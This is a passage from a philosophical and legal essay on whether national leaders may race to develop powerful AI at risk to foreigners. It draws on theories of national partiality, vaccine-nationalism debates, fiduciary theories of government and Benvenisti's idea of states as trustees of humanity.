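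He doubted that being alike gives compatriots a reason to favour one another. When experimenters told people that they belonged to a group that overestimates the number of dots on a screen, they began to favour its other members, so feeling loyal to a group is very little evidence that its members should favour one another. Shared values seem more important, but some compatriots lack them and many foreigners have them.

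McMahan instead based national partiality on fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from their compatriots' cooperation owe them something in return. Nearly everyone is also indebted to their nation for a language, a culture and many of the things that make a decent life possible. These debts are a plausible reason for citizens, and for officials acting on their behalf, to put the nation first. But people may not repay a debt with what belongs to someone else. However much Americans owe America, they may not repay it with the safety of Kenyans, just as a son may not repay his parents with a neighbour's savings.

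McMahan thought the scope for partiality depends on what a person is doing. It is widest when people give away benefits they are free to keep, as parents do when they buy presents for their own child. Some partiality is allowed in preventing harm, since most people think a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers. Much less is allowed in causing harm, since a parent may not kill an innocent child to provide organs for two of their own children. McMahan expected partiality toward compatriots to be even more restricted, because their ties are weaker than those within families.

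### Whether racing is more like harming or failing to help

A government can favour its own people in each of these ways during an AI race. If it keeps a new medicine for its citizens, it withholds a benefit. If it refuses to share safety research with a foreign laboratory, it fails to prevent a harm. But if it pays for a powerful system and tells the developers to skip tests, and the system then escapes control, the government has helped cause the disaster. The most worrying parts of racing are therefore closer to harming than to failing to help.

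Goodin's example of factory fumes is a good answer to leaders who might say that companies build the AI systems and governments merely fail to stop them. A government that lets a factory poison people across the border does wrong even if it does not own the factory, and it has even less excuse if it subsidised the factory and urged it to work faster.

Unlike McMahan's organ case, an AI race does not involve certain and intentional killing. This difference matters, but a leader who races still risks harming outsiders, which is different from failing to help them. A father who speeds through a village to get his daughter to an exam on time endangers the villagers, and his love for her is a poor excuse.

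A realist could raise the harder objection that restraint might leave even foreigners worse off if the rival is more careless. Racing would then count as preventing harm, but the leader would not need national partiality to defend it, because a person who cared equally about everyone would do the same. Partiality matters to the argument only if racing makes outsiders less safe for the sake of citizens, and McMahan allows partiality the least scope in that case.

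### How much more a compatriot would have to count

Some people would rather weigh harms than sort them into kinds. About 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people are American. Suppose, using an invented figure for illustration, that racing adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. Multiplying each population by that added chance gives about 340,000 more expected deaths at home and 7.9 million more abroad. The losses abroad weigh less than the losses at home only if each American counts more than about 23 times as much as a foreigner.

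The race endangers Americans too, so even a leader who gave them that much weight would have reason to race only if racing protected them from something else, such as conquest by a rival. If only Americans gain this protection and each of them counts *w* times as much as a foreigner, the race must save more than 340,000 + (7.86 million ÷ *w*) American lives on average. Dividing that number by the American population gives the break-even cut in each American's risk of death from other causes.

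| Weight of each American compared with a foreigner | Expected American lives the race must save | Equivalent cut in each American's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.2 million | 2.4 percentage points |
| 10 times | 1.1 million | 0.33 percentage points |
| 23 times | 680,000 | 0.20 percentage points |
| 100 times | 420,000 | 0.12 percentage points |
| Foreigners count for nothing | 340,000 | 0.10 percentage points |

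The calculation does not always favour restraint. A leader who counted each American ten times could accept the gamble if it spared Americans a 1-in-300 chance of death, and someone who feared a hostile superintelligence might well think the chance was higher. The result also depends on a country's size. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the losses at home and abroad would balance if its leaders counted each citizen about five times. New Zealand's leaders would have to count each citizen more than 1,500 times. It would be strange if living in a large country gave people so much more right to endanger everyone else.

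Several theories reject this arithmetic. Goodin argues that compatriots do not count for more than outsiders, and that officials simply have more to do for them. McMahan's examples suggest that a weight that suits rescues does not suit harming. A parent who saves their one child rather than two strangers seems to give that child more than twice the weight of a stranger. If the same weight applied to killing, it would be permissible for the parent to kill four strangers to save two of their own children, which almost nobody believes.

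Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects, and are reluctant to add up small burdens across many people. On this view, a Kenyan's complaint about an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death is no stronger because billions of others face the same risk. The figure of 23 is then irrelevant, which could help a leader who wants to race if each American would gain more safety than each Kenyan would lose. But the leader would still have to explain to the Kenyan why she should bear a risk that benefits other people.

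People who take Kennan's argument about agency to an extreme would reject the calculation of expected deaths because they think an official should not weigh foreigners' losses at all. Others would say it counts too little, since it leaves out every later generation that human extinction would prevent from living.

### The limit proposed for vaccines

In 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, officials had to decide how far to put their own residents first. India held back exports that spring during a severe wave of infections at home. STAT reported in April that most Americans thought they should get their shots before their country donated any doses.

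*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, argued that a government could keep vaccine doses for its residents only as long as it needed them to hold deaths down to the level of a bad flu season, and only if it was also taking reasonable public health measures. After that it had to do its part in sharing vaccine with other countries. The severe flu season of 2017–18 killed more than 50,000 Americans by official estimates. The number of doses a country could keep would depend on how the virus behaved.

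Emanuel and colleagues chose influenza because societies already accept it as a background risk. Governments try to reduce deaths from flu, but they do not declare an emergency or impose severe lockdowns. The threshold, they argued, was therefore not arbitrary. They rejected the idea that a country could keep more doses because it had invented the vaccine, its taxpayers had funded the research, it wanted to end every economic and social burden, or it had handled the pandemic badly. In a podcast that July, Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Two, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel said that no country could justify vaccinating all its residents first. Someone might defend keeping doses until a country reached herd immunity, when enough people are immune to stop the disease spreading, but he thought the duty to share might begin earlier.

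Cosmopolitan critics thought even this gave residents too much. Nicole Hassoun, whose view *Stockpiling Basic Medical Equipment for Public Health Emergencies and "The-Right-Thing-To-Do"* summarises, holds that nationality is ethically irrelevant, so governments should share stockpiles between countries on the same principles they use at home. Another objection is that the flu standard counts only deaths. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* (2025) points out that measures against the pandemic also caused unemployment, hunger and school dropouts. Emanuel answered in the podcast that lockdowns tend to ease once deaths fall. This is reasonable for most countries, although a cautious government might keep schools closed longer.

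The vaccine debate was mostly about sharing a benefit, where national partiality is easiest to defend, and Emanuel and colleagues still thought it was no longer justified once the emergency at home was over. By analogy, a government might keep an AI lead while a rival put its people in serious danger, but have to share the benefits of AI more widely once that danger had passed. Applied to AI, the condition about public health measures would mean that a government that had increased the danger to its own people by racing could not fairly cite that danger as a reason for more priority.

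The numerical part of the proposal is much harder to apply to AI. People have lived with influenza for centuries and know roughly what it does, but no society has agreed on what background risk of human extinction it will accept. Even if Americans did agree on one, that would not make the risk acceptable to Kenyans.

### The case for putting citizens far ahead

The best defence of officials who strongly favour their own citizens starts from what a state demands of those citizens. It taxes them, makes them obey its laws and may conscript them. In return they get security and other public goods, which only their combined efforts can provide. An official who used the results of those efforts to benefit everyone on earth equally would be treating citizens as a resource. Foreigners also have their own governments, so citizens whose leaders tried to be impartial would be the only people without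 a government on their side.

*EU's Ordering of COVID-19 Vaccine Doses* applies a view of this kind to the European Union, arguing that it should have ordered more vaccine. The article argues that each government is responsible to its own population, and that Europeans probably would not have accepted 100,000 extra deaths in the EU to prevent 100,000 elsewhere. It also cites the German legal scholar Volker Erb, who thought his government committed a crime by failing to speed up procurement as much as it could.

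This argument explains why a president may spend far more on protecting Americans than on protecting anyone else. Fiduciary theorists later considered whether a president's mandate allows spending citizens' money on foreigners at all. But the argument does much less to justify harming foreigners. Citizens have first claim on what their taxes and labour produce, and they did not produce the safety of people in Kenya. Ordering vaccine for Europeans might leave other people waiting longer, but nobody suggested that the EU could test unsafe vaccines on Kenyans to get them to Europeans sooner. *COVID-19 Pandemic and Equal Access to Vaccines* reports that even some defenders of vaccine nationalism accept it only if it neither violates human rights nor makes poverty worse.

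The case for heavy partiality is strongest when holding back would leave a leader's own people exposed to a dangerous rival. Such partiality could justify some proportionate, unintended danger to outsiders when a government has no safer way to protect its citizens from conquest, but not when it wants to make them richer or keep their country in the lead.

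## Loyalty and care in fiduciary theories of government, from 1999

Even if leaders may not endanger foreigners to win a national lead in AI, they might still have no right to use that lead to benefit them. The lead belongs to the citizens, and people who manage someone else's property usually may not give it away. Private law has detailed rules about this, and since the 1990s some legal scholars have applied them to governments. The rules give some support to the view that leaders have a duty to race, but they also show how far that view goes beyond the ordinary idea of serving others faithfully.

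### Power over someone else's affairs

A fiduciary holds discretionary power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Suppose a trustee looks after an orphan's inheritance. The trustee needs discretion because no instructions can cover every future change in the market. The orphan has to trust the trustee because a child cannot check the accounts, and the orphan is vulnerable because a dishonest or foolish trustee could lose everything. The law therefore imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires the trustee to act for the beneficiary's purposes, and a duty of care, which requires competence and prudence. A trustee with several beneficiaries must also treat them even-handedly.

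Citizens depend on their government in a similar way. In *Fiduciary Government*, Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues trace the comparison to Plato and Cicero, and quote James Madison, who called the American federal and state governments "different agents and trustees of the people". Scholars largely neglected the idea in the twentieth century until the Australian jurist Paul Finn and others revived it in the 1990s.

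The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent hold that governments are literally fiduciaries. Criddle (2006) found the structure of a trust in American administrative law, where an agency holds entrusted power, elected politicians keep some control over it, and the agency has duties of loyalty and care that it cannot set aside. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) restate their general test of legitimacy, under which a state's actions are legitimate only if people can interpret them as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. A government could pass this test if it built AI systems to protect its people from attack, but not if it built them to intimidate the opposition, however large a lead they gave the country.

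### What loyalty demands of a leader

Private law is strictest about self-interest. Unless the beneficiary agrees, a fiduciary may not enter a deal in which their own interests conflict with the beneficiary's, and must hand over any unauthorised profit, even if they meant well. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor used information he had gained while acting for a family trust to buy shares in a company in which the trust also had a stake. He acted honestly and made money for the trust as well as for himself, but the House of Lords still made him give up his profit.

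A president who owned shares in an AI company would be in much the same position as that solicitor. Faster development and lighter rules might be good for the country, but the president could not judge this fairly while standing to gain from them. Less tangible rewards, such as winning an election by frightening voters about a rival, ought to raise the same suspicion.

Even-handedness matters because a lead in AI would not benefit all citizens equally. Shareholders might profit from a faster race while other people lost their jobs to AI, and a disaster could kill both. No president can do what is best for each of several hundred million people, but Criddle and colleagues describe a more modest ideal of "fair and reasonable regard" for fiduciaries with more than one loyalty. Rave (2016) points out that company law requires majority shareholders to consider the minority's interests when they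 vote, and applies the idea to ballot measures that take protections away from minority groups. By the same reasoning, a leader could not defend a gamble simply by showing that most citizens would gain.

### From serving citizens to maximising their advantage

The duty-to-race view also requires the claim that a loyal leader must get citizens the largest advantage available. An English case about pensions seems to support this claim. In the early 1980s the miners' leader Arthur Scargill and other union trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped investing abroad and in industries that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them in 1984, holding that trustees must set aside their own political views and serve the beneficiaries' best interests, which in a pension fund are normally financial. He even thought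 that trustees might have to act dishonourably, though not illegally, for their beneficiaries. On this model, a president who slowed down AI for the sake of people abroad would be putting a cause ahead of the people a president is supposed to serve, as Scargill had tried to do with the scheme's beneficiaries.

But pension trustees have a duty to seek the best return because a pension fund exists to pay pensions. Megarry allowed that if all the beneficiaries strongly disapproved of alcohol or armaments, profits from such things might not benefit them. A state has no single purpose. The preamble to the US Constitution lists justice, domestic tranquillity, the common defence, the general welfare and liberty, and a lead over other countries is at most a means to some of these.

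A lead is also a relative good. A trustee must look after an orphan's inheritance but has no duty to make the orphan richer than the neighbours. If a treaty left both the United States and China with less powerful AI but made Americans safer, an American leader who signed it would have served them well even if the country's lead shrank. Relative position does matter more for security than for wealth, but this, like the realists' arguments, supports only having enough power to be safe.

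Other people's rights also limit loyalty, since trustees must still be just, as Sidgwick pointed out. Company law sets a similar limit. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine run by Massey Energy killed 29 miners, and shareholders accused the company's leaders of tolerating safety violations for profit. The Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote the next year that managers cannot be loyal to a company by knowingly making it break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A fiduciary who refuses to wrong an outsider therefore does not fail the beneficiary, because the duty of loyalty never required that wrong. If racing would wrong people abroad, a president who held back would not have dirty hands, since holding back would not break any duty to citizens.

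This argument is less decisive for AI than for coal mines, because few laws limit what one country's AI may do to people in another. A leader could obey all those laws and still endanger millions. Under fiduciary theory, leaders have no duty to wrong outsiders, but the theory doesn't explain when a risk wrongs someone. That explanation has to come from philosophers such as Nagel and McMahan.

### Prudence and a small chance of total loss

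The classic test of a trustee's care comes from an 1830 Massachusetts case. John McLean had left $50,000 in trust to pay his widow an income for life, after which Harvard College and a Boston hospital were to divide the capital. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and the college and the hospital sued. Judge Samuel Putnam found for the trustees, observing that capital is at risk however it is invested. He held that trustees need only act as prudent people do when managing their own long-term savings, considering the probable safety of the capital as well as the income.

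The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law of 1994 that most American states have adopted, ties acceptable risk to the trust's purpose. A trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means can bear less risk than one building up a fortune for a rich young heir. Trustees may hold some very risky shares if the rest of the portfolio could absorb the loss. Courts must judge trustees by what they could have known when they decided, not by how things turned out.

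Investors can tolerate the risk in a portfolio because its parts rarely all fail at once, but a country cannot spread the risk of extinction in this way. Suppose a trustee could stake an orphan's entire inheritance on a bet with a 98 per cent chance of doubling it and a 2 per cent chance of losing it all. On average, the bet would nearly double the money (0.98 × 2 = 1.96). After ten such bets, the inheritance would on average be more than 800 times as large (1.96¹⁰ ≈ 837), but there would be an 18 per cent chance of having nothing left (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). No prudent trustee would take this risk, because an orphan needs enough to live on much more than a fortune. Similarly, a leader could not justify a small chance of losing the whole population by pointing to a large average gain in national income. If each new generation of AI carried its own small risk, the total risk would grow over a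 long race, as it does over the ten bets.

Prudence does not always favour caution, however. A trustee who does nothing while a fund is in danger is also imprudent, and a country that a rival is likely to conquer might reasonably take risks that would be foolish in safer times.

McLean's trust also had future beneficiaries. His widow had an interest in a high income, while the college and the hospital needed the capital to outlast her. A trustee with both kinds of beneficiary may not run down the fund to please the current one. Criddle and colleagues include future citizens among the people an official might have to serve. Ohio State University's *A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy* points out that the duties in a trust run in one direction. A trustee can therefore have duties to people who will never do anything in return, which makes it easier for a trust to accommodate future citizens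 than for an association for mutual benefit to do so.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong people who will never exist, so the claims of future citizens may be weaker if the disaster is extinction. But many children already alive could expect to live into the next century. Future citizens would also have reason to fear permanent subjection to a foreign power, so their claims do not all favour slowing down. These claims count most clearly against accepting an irreversible risk just to get the benefits of AI a few years sooner.

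### Buchanan and the generous official

A leader might also give up part of a lead simply because people abroad need help. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan considered a similar case in *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), which asked how a government could justify to its own citizens the cost of stopping atrocities in another country. The obstacle was a widely held theory that the state is a "discretionary association", which exists for the mutual advantage of its members. On that theory, officials who spend its resources on anyone else breach their fiduciary duty. Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, sets out Buchanan's argument against the theory, which runs roughly as follows:

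1. If the state is a discretionary association, it must aim only to advance its own citizens' interests.
2. States sometimes have a moral duty to intervene abroad for humanitarian reasons, for example to stop a genocide.
3. A state with such a duty must sometimes aim to advance the interests of people who are not its citizens.
4. So the state is not a discretionary association.

Buchanan thought that adding democracy to the theory would not save it. If officials had to carry out whatever their citizens voted for, the citizens could vote for a rescue. But if every electorate voted never to help anyone, the theory would still permit all states to ignore all massacres. He believed that people have a natural duty to help bring everyone under just institutions, and that they may use their states to do so if the burden is reasonable.

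Arvan replies that the theory's best-known supporters never held the version Buchanan attacked. John Locke thought that everyone has a duty to preserve mankind, and that people in extreme need have a right to some of what others have to spare. John Rawls thought that a state must promote basic human rights everywhere to justify itself to outsiders. Both let a state pursue its members' advantage only after it has met such duties, so outsiders can demand something from it, though less than its citizens can. This is a good defence of Locke and Rawls, but it rejects the claim that a state must serve only its members, and the duty-to-race view depends on that claim.

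Buchanan went further in his 2005 chapter *In the national interest*. He criticised what he called the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis, which holds that the national interest alone should always determine a state's foreign policy. The duty-to-race view is close to this thesis applied to AI. *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* (Parsons 2007) explains that Buchanan also thought a Permissible Exclusivity Thesis, which allows states to attend only to the national interest, was inconsistent with taking human rights seriously. If he was right, this objection also applies to the risk-permission view, at least where it lets a leader ignore outsiders completely.

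An obvious reply to Buchanan is that officials may not be generous with what belongs to others. Sidgwick thought this had some force, and some American lawyers treat it as a constitutional rule. Independence Institute's *A Rule for Curbing Wasteful Spending* criticises modern foreign aid by quoting an old legal opinion that a tax for "giving aids and subsidies to a foreign nation" would be indefensible. On this view, officials who give away public money are like a trustee who gives away an orphan's inheritance, which is theft even when the cause is good.

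This is right about gifts, but a leader who avoids harming outsiders, or gives them what they are owed, is not making a gift. Trustees, likewise, must pay a trust's debts before they distribute money to its beneficiaries. If Buchanan is right that citizens have a natural duty to people abroad, a leader who gives something up to fulfil that duty is meeting an obligation the citizens already have. Citizens can also authorise real gifts through their legislature, much as adult beneficiaries can consent to a trustee's donation.

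The reply does rule out giving up an advantage without citizens' authority when outsiders have no claim to it. Giving a valuable and harmless AI model to the whole world for free might be an example, but delaying a model that could kill people abroad would not be. The restraint-permission view therefore still holds in the cases that matter most. However, Buchanan's natural duty applies only when it doesn't require unreasonable sacrifice, so a leader could not use it to justify leaving citizens defenceless.

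### Burke's judgment and the voters' wishes

A prudent trustee has to know how much risk is acceptable. The person who sets up a private trust can specify this, and a client can tell a financial adviser how much they are prepared to lose, but a country has nobody in quite this position. If a leader is an agent, as Kennan thought governments were, citizens' current wishes should presumably determine the acceptable risk, but the leader's own judgment of citizens' interests has more weight if the leader is more like a trustee.

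Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the second view in 1774, after the voters of Bristol elected him to Parliament. He told them that a representative owes constituents "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Six years later, facing defeat, he withdrew from the election there. Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, defends Burke against the charge of paternalism on the ground that Burke thought representatives had to learn from the people they served. Burke also spent decades opposing the East India Company's abuses on behalf of Indians who could not vote for him. His idea of representation therefore extended beyond voters, though here it covered only people under British power.

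Secrecy makes it hard for a leader to follow voters' wishes. Voters who have not seen the intelligence about a rival, or the results of a laboratory's safety tests, can have a general attitude to AI but not an informed wish about a particular decision. Madison faced a similar difficulty at the private convention that drafted the US Constitution. According to Jackson, he said that no member knew what his constituents thought, let alone what they would think if they had the members' information. A leader could try to decide as citizens would if they knew the facts. This is sensible, but it is a weak safeguard because leaders can easily persuade themselves that well-informed people would agree with them.

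Criddle and Fox-Decent offer a somewhat better safeguard in their account of care. A fiduciary must clarify the problem, find out which actions are permissible, weigh their advantages and drawbacks, and reasonably justify its choice. A president could do this in secret and then show the reasoning to legislators with security clearance. She could also announce in advance how much danger would make her stop a project, since this would reveal little about the project's progress.

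When experts disagree about whether an AI system might escape control, a majority vote cannot settle the question, so leaders have to judge the evidence. But leaders have no special expertise in how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. Officials could estimate the risk and let citizens decide, through public debate and their legislature, how much of it to accept, much as a patient relies on a surgeon's diagnosis but decides whether to have the operation.

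If citizens have not decided how much risk to accept, a leader should probably assume they would tolerate very little chance of losing everything, because they can usually correct excessive caution later. The exception is a delay that would give a rival an irreversible advantage.

### The case against fiduciary government

Many legal scholars think it is a mistake to treat governments as fiduciaries. In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis argues that officials do not serve a definite group of beneficiaries with a single goal to maximise. He also thinks fiduciary duties have often worked badly when American courts applied them to government. In the 1970s, federal prosecutors began charging officials with depriving the public of their "honest services" in very broad circumstances. One court held that the governor of Maryland could be liable for promoting a law that benefited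 his friends in the racetrack business, although nobody had shown that they bribed him. The Supreme Court later limited the offence to bribes and kickbacks.

Courts do not always treat the US government as an ordinary trustee, even when it manages money in trust for Native American tribes. A private beneficiary can often see the legal advice a trustee received about running the trust. The Supreme Court denied this right to the Jicarilla Apache Nation in 2011, partly because the government represents many competing interests.

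Jackson worries that fiduciary duties would give judges too much power. She imagines a court striking down a climate law because legislators paid too little attention to research by fossil fuel companies. An AI company could attack a safety law in the same way. She thinks company law is a better model for government than trust law, because it leaves most decisions to directors and relies on elections to hold them accountable.

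Bray and Miller, in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, reject the claim that the US Constitution imposes fiduciary duties on the president. They point out that there was no general "fiduciary law" in 1789, only separate rules for trusts, agents and so on. They also distrust the argument because it is so flexible. Scholars first used it against Barack Obama's health care law, then to suggest that a court could find Donald Trump guilty of self-dealing. Bray and Miller accept that philosophers have described public office as a trust since antiquity, but treat this as moral guidance that courts cannot enforce.

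In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, Leib and Galoob (2016) think the fiduciary model suits judges but is unlikely to work for international law. In their view, fiduciaries must deliberate properly, act for the right reasons and keep looking for new information about their beneficiaries' interests, whereas international law is concerned with how states behave. They imagine a state that refuses to extradite people to a country that tortures its prisoners. The state doesn't know about the torture and refuses in order to please a third country. It has complied with human rights law, but it has not acted out of loyalty to the people it protected.

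Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that private law does not examine a fiduciary's motives either. A trustee who serves a beneficiary well out of religious solidarity, or from fear of a lawsuit, has fulfilled her duty. The test is whether she gave proper regard to the beneficiary's interests and can justify what she did. They add that international law often applies this test too. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the United Nations Committee Against Torture held that a state can breach its duty not to deport people to face torture even if no torture follows, because the wrong is to disregard a serious danger. Similarly, a leader who raced without properly investigating the danger would have breached the duty of care even if the technology turned out to be safe.

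In their chapter of *Fiduciary Government*, Criddle and Fox-Decent also respond to the objection that officials must balance competing interests. They point out that lawyers and doctors already serve the public as well as their clients and patients. Lawyers, for example, may not deceive a court to win a case. Miller and Gold add that some fiduciaries pursue abstract purposes instead of serving particular people, so a theory of public office need not identify specific beneficiaries. These replies make the fiduciary model more plausible for governments, but less like the pension fund that seemed to support a duty to maximise.

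Endicott (2018), in *The Public Trust*, accepts that officials hold power in trust, but only in the sense that they must use it for the public good. That claim could survive even if the analogy fails. Police officers should not treat a man who is planning a murder as a beneficiary, and a public body does not always owe loyalty to the individuals it helps. In an English case reported in 1941, a public board repaired a flood defence so badly that a farm stayed under water for months when it could have drained within days. The farmer lost his claim for compensation. Endicott thinks this was justifiable because the board's duty to deal with floods was a duty to serve the public good, not that farmer in particular.

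On Endicott's account, officials must still put their private interests aside, so a president could not use AI policy to get rich. But the president no longer has a fixed group of beneficiaries for whom he or she must obtain as much as possible. The critics' arguments therefore weaken the duty-to-race view more than the restraint-permission view. If a president must serve the public good, which has many parts, it is a matter of judgment whether a larger lead or a safer world would serve it better.

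That freedom of judgment also supports the risk-permission view, because a leader could sincerely believe that a dangerous gamble was good for the country. Citizens could object that the leader had been careless with their lives. People abroad would need a different argument, since Endicott's principle concerns the good of a political community they do not belong to.

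## States as trustees of humanity in international law, from 2013

Some international lawyers argue that governments hold their power partly on behalf of people in other countries. If they are right, a U.S. president who ignores a danger to Kenyans neglects people the office is supposed to serve, even if doing so benefits Americans.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti compared the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thought states today are more like families with small apartments in a crowded tower block, who have nowhere else to live. Such a family can paint its walls any colour, but it should talk to the neighbours before doing something that could endanger them, such as storing explosives.

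### Why a state might owe anything to foreigners

In *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article, Benvenisti gave three grounds for his view. One is self-determination. Peoples have a right to govern themselves so that their members can have some control over their own lives. But decisions made in Washington can shape lives in Nairobi, and Kenyans have no say in them even if their own government is democratic. If every government listens only to its own people, self-determination partly fails to give people that control.

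Another ground is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently from citizens. Kennan, who called the government an agent, took it for granted that it acts for its own society. Benvenisti accepts that there may be good reasons to give citizens priority, but thinks a government must be able to state them.

His last argument is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the rest of humanity an explanation. This applies better to rivers and minerals than to AI, since American laboratories did not take their systems from a shared resource, although the systems did learn from text by people all over the world. The argument from self-determination applies much better to AI, because few decisions could affect foreigners' lives more than the decision to build a superintelligence.

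### What a trustee state would have to give up

Benvenisti limited himself to a minimum that would bind legislatures, executives and courts alike:

- A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy.
- It must give the people its policies affect a voice in its decisions.
- It must accommodate foreigners' interests when doing so costs it nothing.
- In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some cost.

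These duties hold even if other states do not reciprocate, though a state may consider the lack of reciprocity when it decides what to do. Benvenisti kept the list short because he did not want to impose global burdens on states before there were fair ways to share them.

Most of the time, then, a trustee state gives up only some time and attention. An American president could meet the third duty by warning other governments about a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, as long as the warning didn't help a rival. The duty to give people a voice would require bigger changes. American agencies already accept comments from foreigners on many draft regulations, but the law exempts military and foreign affairs, and a president would probably classify decisions about an AI race that way.

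The duty-to-race view allows a government to accommodate foreigners when this requires no sacrifice, so it conflicts with Benvenisti's list mainly over catastrophes. A duty to make sacrifices in a catastrophe most naturally means sending help after a famine or an earthquake, but it would be strange if a government had to give up something to relieve a disaster it did not cause and could refuse to give up anything to avoid causing one. How much it must give up is less clear. Benvenisti's concern about burdens suggests a modest sacrifice, and giving up a large part of a national lead may be more than that.

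### Doubts about the foundations

In *AJIL Symposium*, the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden agreed that states have moral duties beyond their borders but doubted that Benvenisti had found the right basis for them. Benvenisti relied on equal moral worth without explaining why people have it, and McCrudden thought the explanation affects what follows from equal worth. He also saw no historical evidence that humanity had ever authorised states to hold territory on its behalf. Benvenisti could answer this by treating the authorisation as a moral idea, much as philosophers treat the social contract, but that idea would then need its own moral defence.

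McCrudden also denied that the duties were minimal, because they apply to every decision that might harm anyone abroad. His example was British politicians who wanted to defy the European Court of Human Rights over votes for prisoners. Their defiance might encourage much less democratic governments to ignore the court. Under Benvenisti's theory, Parliament would have to consider this effect, and perhaps judges would too. McCrudden preferred to rely on enlightened self-interest, states' promises or membership of a shared community.

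This objection has less force for AI. Even the shortest list of human rights would include the right to life, so a leader need not accept all of Benvenisti's theory to have a duty to consider dangers to foreigners' lives. But McCrudden's alternatives don't fully replace the theory. As with Kennan's argument, self-interest gives a leader little reason to protect people abroad when the danger falls mostly on them, and states have promised each other very little about AI.

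### The colonial trustee

Powerful countries have often claimed to rule other people for their own good. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that the earth belongs to mankind in general, an idea Benvenisti borrowed. In 1758, Vattel used it to defend European colonists who took land from peoples he thought did not need it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that were dividing up Africa professed concern for Africans' welfare. The editors' *Introduction* (2015) to a symposium in the journal *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* describes trusteeship as deeply embedded in this brutal imperialism, and calls it unsurprising that most scholars abandoned the idea for decades.

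Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) note in *Pollution* that the United States was administering the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trusteeship at the time of the 1954 hydrogen bomb test. The United States was therefore formally the trustee of the islanders whom its fallout sickened.

Benvenisti replied that his version limits powerful countries instead of licensing them to intervene. It gives foreigners a voice in the state's decisions but gives the state no new power over them. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he added that calling someone a trustee does not mean that anyone should trust them. People cannot check what trustees are doing, so they demand that trustees account for themselves and prove that they are serving the beneficiaries. He preferred "trusteeship" to politer words such as "stewardship" because its history makes people alert to abuse.

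A president who said that America must win the AI race for humanity's sake would be a trustee of the old kind, deciding alone what was good for everyone. Under Benvenisti's version, the president would have to ask the rest of humanity and answer its objections. This is a real difference, but its effect depends on who gets heard. McCrudden pointed out that the duties apply equally to all states, so Haiti would owe Americans a hearing and the United States would owe Haitians one. In practice, a large American AI company could probably use this right in Haiti much more effectively than a Haitian farmer could use it in the United States.

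### No enforcer and two loyalties

No court or police force can make a government carry out these duties. In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, an argument that Criddle and Fox-Decent examine in *Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* (2026). When it lost that argument, the United States stopped taking part in the case. The court ruled against it in 1986, but it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

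A duty can exist without an enforcer, so a leader who wants to know what the office requires cannot dismiss a duty just because breaking it would go unpunished. But Sidgwick had a point when he tied some duties to a reasonable expectation that others will keep them. How much other states' conduct matters depends on the duty. An American president gives up little by listening to Kenyans, even if China listens to nobody, but could give up a great deal by delaying a powerful AI system while China keeps developing its own.

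The other difficulty is divided loyalty. *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), by Criddle and Fox-Decent, develops a broader theory of trusteeship in which states are fiduciaries of their own people and also, individually and collectively, of humanity. Private law treats divided loyalty in a fiduciary with suspicion, and voters could reasonably ask whose interests their president is serving.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Climate Change*, argue that states have two roles. A state represents its people and should bargain zealously for them, but it is also a joint steward of humanity and should keep everyone's claims, including its own, within what is fair. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, China and India rejected a "phase-out" of coal power but agreed to a "phasedown". Criddle and Fox-Decent think the two roles probably left them free to do this.

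The answer works while there is something to bargain over. A president could press for AI treaty terms that suited American companies, as long as the terms were fair to other countries. The answer gives less guidance if talks collapse and the president must choose between a more dangerous race and a serious risk of defeat.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges described present generations as "trustees of humanity tasked with preserving dignified living conditions" and passing them on. Unlike a judgment, which binds the parties to a case, an advisory opinion does not bind states, but Gamboa, Munda and colleagues (2025) credit this one with great moral and persuasive authority.

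The phrase gives Benvenisti less support than it seems to, because its trustees are the people now alive rather than governments, and they hold the world for later generations rather than for foreigners. The court also treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and such a guide cannot displace those rules or go beyond their limits.

Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, nevertheless finds the judges' reasoning strikingly close to his theory. He argues that they rejected a purely domestic idea of what states are responsible for, placed sovereignty within a wider legal order and required states to consider others. He also thinks his theory can settle when states' duties about greenhouse gases began, which the judges left open.

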